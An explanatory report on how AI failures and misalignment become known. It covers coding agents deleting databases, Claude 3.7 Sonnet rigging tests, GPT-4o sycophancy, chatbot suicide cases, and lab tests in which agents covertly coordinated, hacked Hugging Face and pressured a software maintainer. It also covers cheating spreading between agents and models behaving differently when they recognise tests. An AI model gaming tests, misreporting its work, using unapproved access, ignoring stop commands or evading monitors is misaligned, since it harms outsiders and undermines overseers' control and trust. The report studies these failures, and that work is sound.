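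Most incident records also don't show how often a system was used. Mengesha and colleagues estimated this for conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. By their estimate, these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12 over the same period, a sixfold increase, while the estimated share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%.

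Those shares are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took them from OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations and applied them to every conversation and every company's chatbot. They estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. But even if the true number of bad conversations in 2025 were a hundredth of their estimate, there would have been 40,000, compared with 12 entries in the database.

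Counts like these can't show which applications are more dangerous. Individual cases with reliable dates are more useful, because they show when a product became available, when it failed and how long the public took to find out.

### Coding agents: rigged tests and deleted databases

GitHub's Copilot began suggesting code to programmers in 2021. A bad suggestion had no effect until a programmer accepted it, so the failures that drew the most attention came later, once AI agents could edit files and run commands by themselves.

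Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It disclosed at the time that the model sometimes made tests pass without solving the problem. For example, if a test checks that a function returns 120 when given 5, a model can write a function that returns 120 for 5 and does nothing useful with other numbers. Sometimes the model altered the test instead. Both are reward hacking, a form of misalignment. Anthropic had found this behavior in its own testing but released the model anyway. In May it said its next models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

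The best-known destructive case came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin also said that the agent had filled a database with records of about 4,000 invented people and misreported test results. Replit apologised within days and began to separate customers' live databases from the copies its agent works on.

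The deletion may have been a plain error, if the agent lost track of its instructions. The false test results are closer to misalignment, because they made unfinished work look finished. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this as an explanation. A language model generates such a statement the same way it generates any other text, so the statement is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

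Similar losses followed at other companies. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated part of a live system the previous December, interrupting a cost-tracking service in one region of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, but the incident looks like a simple mistake on either account.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-course site DataTalks.Club, published an unusually detailed account of another incident. In February 2026, Claude Code was removing duplicate cloud resources for him when it ran a command that destroyed the live site's database, which held two and a half years of students' coursework. The agent was working from a file that described the live system, and Grigorev had assumed it would delete only the duplicates. Amazon recovered the data about a day later. This too was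 a plain error, and Grigorev accepted much of the blame.

A case at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, is harder to classify. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working on a test system. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Within nine seconds the live data and the recent backups were gone, though the hosting company later recovered them. The agent seems to have made an error in assuming that the volume belonged only to the test system. Using a key that nobody had given it for the task is closer to misalignment, because the agent got around an obstacle in a way the user had not approved.

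Coding tolerates errors well because of tests and version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Its failures are also easy to document, because agents log each command, users can usually read the log, and many programmers like to publish accounts of what went wrong. But version control normally protects code, not the data a running program has collected, which may be why so many of the known cases involve deleted databases. A ruined code file can usually be restored within minutes, so it is rarely reported.

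### Public chat: the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Its clearest case of misalignment came from OpenAI's update to the GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

On 2 May, OpenAI attributed the flattery to a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the influence of another one that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might have made the flattery worse in some cases.

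OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. A trial that depends on whether users like a model is badly suited to detecting sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

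In this case, early, low-stakes use did screen out a misaligned system within days. But the change was abrupt, so users could compare the new version with the one they had talked to a week earlier. A model that became slightly more flattering with each update might have gone unnoticed. Some users also valued the qualities that worried others. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people asked for the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

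### Public chat: harm that builds up slowly

Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with one of these characters. The case became widely known that October, when Setzer's mother sued. Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August.

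Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several such cases in January 2026. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. Suicide usually has several causes, and neither a complaint nor a settlement establishes how much a chatbot contributed.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Setzer's case to explain why ordinary testing misses this kind of harm. A long relationship with a chatbot can end badly even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold, so a test that grades replies one at a time can pass them all. If one reply in 200 is slightly too agreeable, a user who gets 100 replies a day will receive about 90 of these in six months, and they may all concern the same delusion or feeling of hopelessness. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safety training may also become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

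People outside the conversation seldom see the harm developing. The user may find the chatbot comforting and not want to complain, and relatives often discover the messages only after a crisis. They then have to find a lawyer and decide whether to make their loss public. Incident databases take even longer to record cases. Atherton's list includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt in March 2025, but the AI Incident Database added it no earlier than May 2026.

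The company that runs a chatbot can see far more than outsiders can. Mengesha and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users that December, so the same rate would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week. No outsider could have produced this estimate, which counts users in distress rather than users harmed by ChatGPT.

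These cases include several kinds of failure. If a chatbot doesn't recognise a crisis, it makes a plain error. If it encourages someone's despair because training rewarded agreement, it is misaligned. But a character that invites emotional attachment may be working as the company intended, in which case the fault lies in the product's design. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance and unsuitable settings, not defects in the model. The researchers treat this result as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure.

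### Customer service and personal agents

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a relative's death. It told Moffatt to buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$812. Few customers would pursue such a small sum for 15 months, so most chatbot errors like this one probably never become public.

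Cursor's customers exposed an invented policy much faster. In April 2025 some of them found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. The company's AI support bot told one customer that this was a new security rule, which did not exist. The customer posted the reply online, others began cancelling their subscriptions, and a founder of the company apologised. The bot's answer was also a plain error, and it briefly made what was probably a software fault look like a deliberate decision.

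A support bot that can only talk might misinform people, but more could go wrong once a company lets it change their accounts. Atherton lists an incident dated 31 May 2026 in which Meta's support bot reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. Atherton and McGregor classify this kind of manipulation as a security failure. It can happen even if the bot has no misaligned goal, because a bot that can't distinguish an attacker from an account's owner will help either one.

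Agents used by employees and private users have caused similar trouble. In March 2026, according to another title on Atherton's list, an internal agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Bad advice is an ordinary error unless there is evidence that the agent was pursuing another aim.

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told it to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. It started deleting emails and continued after Yue sent stop commands from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer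 to shut it down.

On this account, the agent made an error, although the result looked like disobedience. The weeks of successful low-stakes use had not exposed the fault, because a small inbox could never have triggered it.

The OECD monitor reports that Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago during a routine edit in November 2026, and that the files were later recoverable. This was a clear error, but it did little lasting harm and might never have become public if it had happened to someone less prominent.

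### How long each failure took to become known

The failure dates in this table refer to the documented cases, and the same faults may have affected other people earlier. For the two deaths, the alleged failures began months before the date given.

| Case | First deployment | First known failure | Public report | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot misstates a refund rule | By November 2022 | November 2022 | February 2024 | Plain error |
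| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer | September 2022 | February 2024 | October 2024 | Disputed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigs tests | February 2025 | By February 2025 | February 2025 | Misalignment (reward hacking) |
| Cursor support bot invents a login rule | By April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Plain error |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | November 2022 | April 2025 | August 2025 | Disputed |
| GPT-4o update flatters users | April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Misalignment (sycophancy) |
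| Replit agent deletes a database | September 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 | Probably plain error, then false reports |
| Amazon's Kiro deletes part of a system | July 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | Plain error |
| Claude Code destroys a course database | February 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 | Plain error |
| OpenClaw deletes emails | November 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Plain error |
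| Meta internal agent exposes data | By March 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | Plain error |
| Cursor agent deletes PocketOS data | November 2024 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Plain error, with unapproved use of a key |
| Meta support bot gives away accounts | By May 2026 | May 2026 | By July 2026 | Security failure |
| Claude deletes lecture notes | By November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | Plain error |

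Error tolerance explains these dates poorly. A wrong answer about a refund is among the least expensive errors in the table, yet it took the longest to become widely known. Deleting a company's database costs far more, and most of those cases became public within weeks. Tolerance probably matters earlier, because companies could release all these products without first persuading a regulator that they were safe.

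The number of uses helps explain why the GPT-4o failure became public quickly, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users when the faulty update arrived. But having that many users did not reveal the slower harms any sooner, and OpenClaw's failure also became public quickly, although far fewer people used it.

Ease of detection best explains how long a failure takes to be reported publicly. A missing database or a sudden change in a familiar chatbot's manner is obvious. A false refund rule looks real until the airline refuses to pay. Amazon's two-month delay has a different explanation, because the people who noticed the failure worked for the company and had little reason to publicise it.

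New abilities best explain when each kind of failure first occurred. Chatbots were giving customers wrong information by 2022, but the deletions began only after companies gave agents access to live systems. The known failures came about ten months after Replit launched its agent, five months after Amazon launched Kiro and three months after OpenClaw appeared. The flattery in GPT-4o likewise followed directly from a change in training.

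These 14 cases are a poor sample because all of them became public. A failure from 2025 that takes three years to surface can't be in the table yet, so the table understates the average delay. A company could run a much better test by enabling an ability, such as deleting files, for a random half of its customers and comparing the failures in its own logs with those that customers report.

### Misalignment that would leave no report

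Plain errors outnumber clear misalignment in the table, but this is weak evidence of how common each is. People recognise a deleted file as a failure whatever caused it, whereas many kinds of misalignment produce work that looks fine. A coding agent may rig a test for a case that a small business never encounters, and the program will seem to work for years. An assistant may favour its maker's products when it recommends software, or put less effort into a task than it could, and the user sees one plausible answer with nothing to compare it with.

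Mild sycophancy is even less likely to produce a complaint. Someone who asks whether an essay is good and gets slightly too much praise has no harm to report, and the AI Incident Database would probably not accept the case. If sycophancy encourages someone to stay in a bad job or keep a doubtful investment, they will have many other explanations for what happened. Deceptive alignment would leave no trace in incident reports, because the model would appear to behave well.

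Even when a failure becomes public, its cause often stays unknown. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that editors had tagged only 48 as having a response from the developer, the deployer or anyone else. Without access to the model's logs and training, outsiders usually can't tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or found a way around it. The companies that hold those logs can rerun the task with a reworded instruction, or try a program on inputs its tests didn't cover.

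## Tests and use inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories can look for failures themselves instead of waiting for customers to notice them. Their researchers can give a model tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, repeat them hundreds of times, and keep a transcript of every action. They can also switch off the filters that customers' versions have.

Suppose a fault appears in 10% of test runs but only 0.1% of ordinary uses, because the product has extra safeguards. If researchers read every transcript, 29 runs give them a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If customers notice and report 1% of failures, it takes about 300,000 uses to have the same chance of at least one report. A hundredfold difference between the two fault rates is realistic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency of the company's models to break into computer systems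 during one test could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Researchers also expect a test to tolerate errors because the targets are supposed to be simulated, no customer relies on the result, and the researchers can delete everything afterwards. In July 2026, agents in two tests took harmful actions against people and companies outside the tests.

### Two tests that reached outsiders

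OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a research model that it never planned to release. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

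The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off cheating as success. This reward hacking was pointless, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, but they don't usually tell the agents to hack anything.

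The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, conducted the second test. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

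Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but even if all five behaved alike, their true rate could still be as high as 7% by the 3/n rule.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario and found that error alone does not explain the attack. Mythos 5 may have mistaken real people for part of the simulation, but it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

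### Why the setting was less tolerant than it looked

Both organisations relaxed their precautions partly because these were tests. OpenAI had monitors on most of its internal coding agents but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. AISI gave its agents open internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved.

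A laboratory can underestimate the cost per error if it counts only its own losses. Suppose each run costs $20 in computing, and in one run in 1,000 the agent does $100,000 of damage to outsiders. The expected damage to outsiders is then $100 per run, five times the computing cost. Neither Hugging Face nor the software maintainer had agreed to bear any such damage. OpenAI bore some of the losses from its own incident, since it paused part of its training and in late August still had its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

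Anthropic's own tests had also reached real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Anthropic says it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. These cases are therefore closer to plain error than the attack in AISI's test, though a careful agent would have stopped once it discovered it was online. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

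### How cheating spreads between agents

OpenAI found that the agents in its test adopted goals from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 controlled experiments involving 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that their design and main analyses were fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem, instructions not to cheat, and a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

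Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other models reacted less strongly. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

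Imitation explains only part of the increase. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 44% of them cheated without seeing another agent do it. In a later experiment that kept the sentence, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. These agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

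When agents copy each other like this, one agent's failure rate is a poor guide to how a team will behave. If 16 agents work on the same problem and each independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat. If the check accepts that cheat and 94% of the agents copy it in the next round, the average rate of cheating across many such teams rises from 7% to about two thirds. Programming tolerates errors largely because tests catch them, but here a faulty test lets the cheating spread.

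The spread of cheating had limits. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. After one planted agent cheated, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

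### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

A team of AI agents can also produce a worse result when none of its members cheats. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that across 12 tasks, teams did better than single agents on business goals but followed ethical rules less well.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to look for the reason. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those 28, the fewest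 that would meet the 95% target, and discharged everyone else would average $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Teams of agents accepted more errors than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that if a model's team behaves well on one task, it will behave well on another.

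Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the patients it missed, or try to fix it. Across all five models, accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap from 24 points to four. That may overstate their importance, because another Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts and knew how each run had ended. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

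Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system.

These failures are hard to classify as plain error or misalignment, because each agent may do its assigned part properly. They also weaken the argument that early, low-stakes use screens out faulty systems, because years of good behaviour by single assistants would be little evidence that a team of the same assistants would behave well.

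### Have customers seen group failures yet?

There seems to be no clear public case of cheating spreading through a team of agents in ordinary commercial use. The deletions of databases and emails that made the news each involved a single agent. AISI reports no clear sign, outside tests, of activity like Mythos 5's. Vaid leaves open how often a first cheat occurs in the teams of agents that companies use.

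This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Large teams of agents are new, and a customer who receives a bad program can't easily tell whether one agent made the mistake or several copied it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. With such logs, a company could check whether its agents rig tests more often in teams than alone.

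### What tests can miss

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer, or worse if it concludes that no real person can be hurt. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

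The fall from 80% to 30% doesn't show whether training improved the model's behaviour or the newer model just recognised more of the simulations. The rate would have fallen just as far if the newer model had recognised five simulations in eight, behaved perfectly in those, and behaved like the older model in the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, developers could dismiss almost any bad result.

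Researchers can also miss behaviour they did not think to look for. AISI expected its agents to use the internet to download tools but did not foresee that they would approach real people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company. Anthropic later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that internal use, because long tasks are hard to test in a short time.

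The public learns only what companies publish or let others investigate. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, but OpenAI set the questions and the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had been communicating without permission since May. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access are not independent.

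Anthropic has since voluntarily given METR broader access for its own incidents, including permission for employees to share confidential information. But the UK's pre-release testing is also voluntary, and Anthropic kept a later model out of it, according to an eWeek headline.

### Laboratories as users of their own strongest systems

Staff at AI laboratories use new models for programming and research before customers get them, so the strongest models work on valuable computer systems early instead of starting with the safest uses. A laboratory can tolerate ordinary coding errors well because it has experts, logs and backups, but it is much less able to tolerate an agent that seizes control of its computers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters.

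In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills wrote that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

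The public can't notice faults in a model it never uses, so a model kept for internal work doesn't get whatever screening low-stakes customers provide. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal model, so detecting the problem depended on OpenAI's staff, who saw early signs but did not act on them in time. In late May, one team noticed agents communicating without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in.

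### Which came first, the laboratory report or the incident?

Researchers described several kinds of misalignment before the public encountered them in products. The laboratory reports below include Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment" and studies that Vaid cites. Some of these behaviours were probably reported even earlier, which would lengthen the gaps between the first laboratory reports and the public's encounters.

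| Behaviour | Early laboratory report | Public incident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking by an AI system | 2016 (boat-racing game) | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigs tests) | About eight years |
| Reward hacking by a language model | June 2024 | February 2025 (the same case) | Eight months |
| Sycophancy | October 2023 | April 2025 (GPT-4o) | 18 months |
| Putting pressure on a person who blocks an agent's goal | June 2025 | February 2026 | Eight months |
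| Cheating that spreads between agents | September 2026 | July 2026 (Hugging Face) | Incident came first |

According to Anthropic (2026), the February 2026 case began when a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to reconsider. Anthropic's researchers had already seen models blackmail fictional executives in simulations.

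The length of each gap between laboratory report and commercial case depends on how broadly one defines the behaviour. If a recommendation algorithm that maximises clicks at its users' expense counts as reward hacking, the public encountered it before the boat race. With a narrower definition, the gap can disappear, as it does for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test-rigging, which Anthropic disclosed when it released the model.

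The spread of cheating between agents is the only failure in the table for which a laboratory report did not come first, even though the incident happened inside a laboratory rather than in a customer's product. OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission in May, but it did not publish this at the time, and outsiders learned of it only after the attack.
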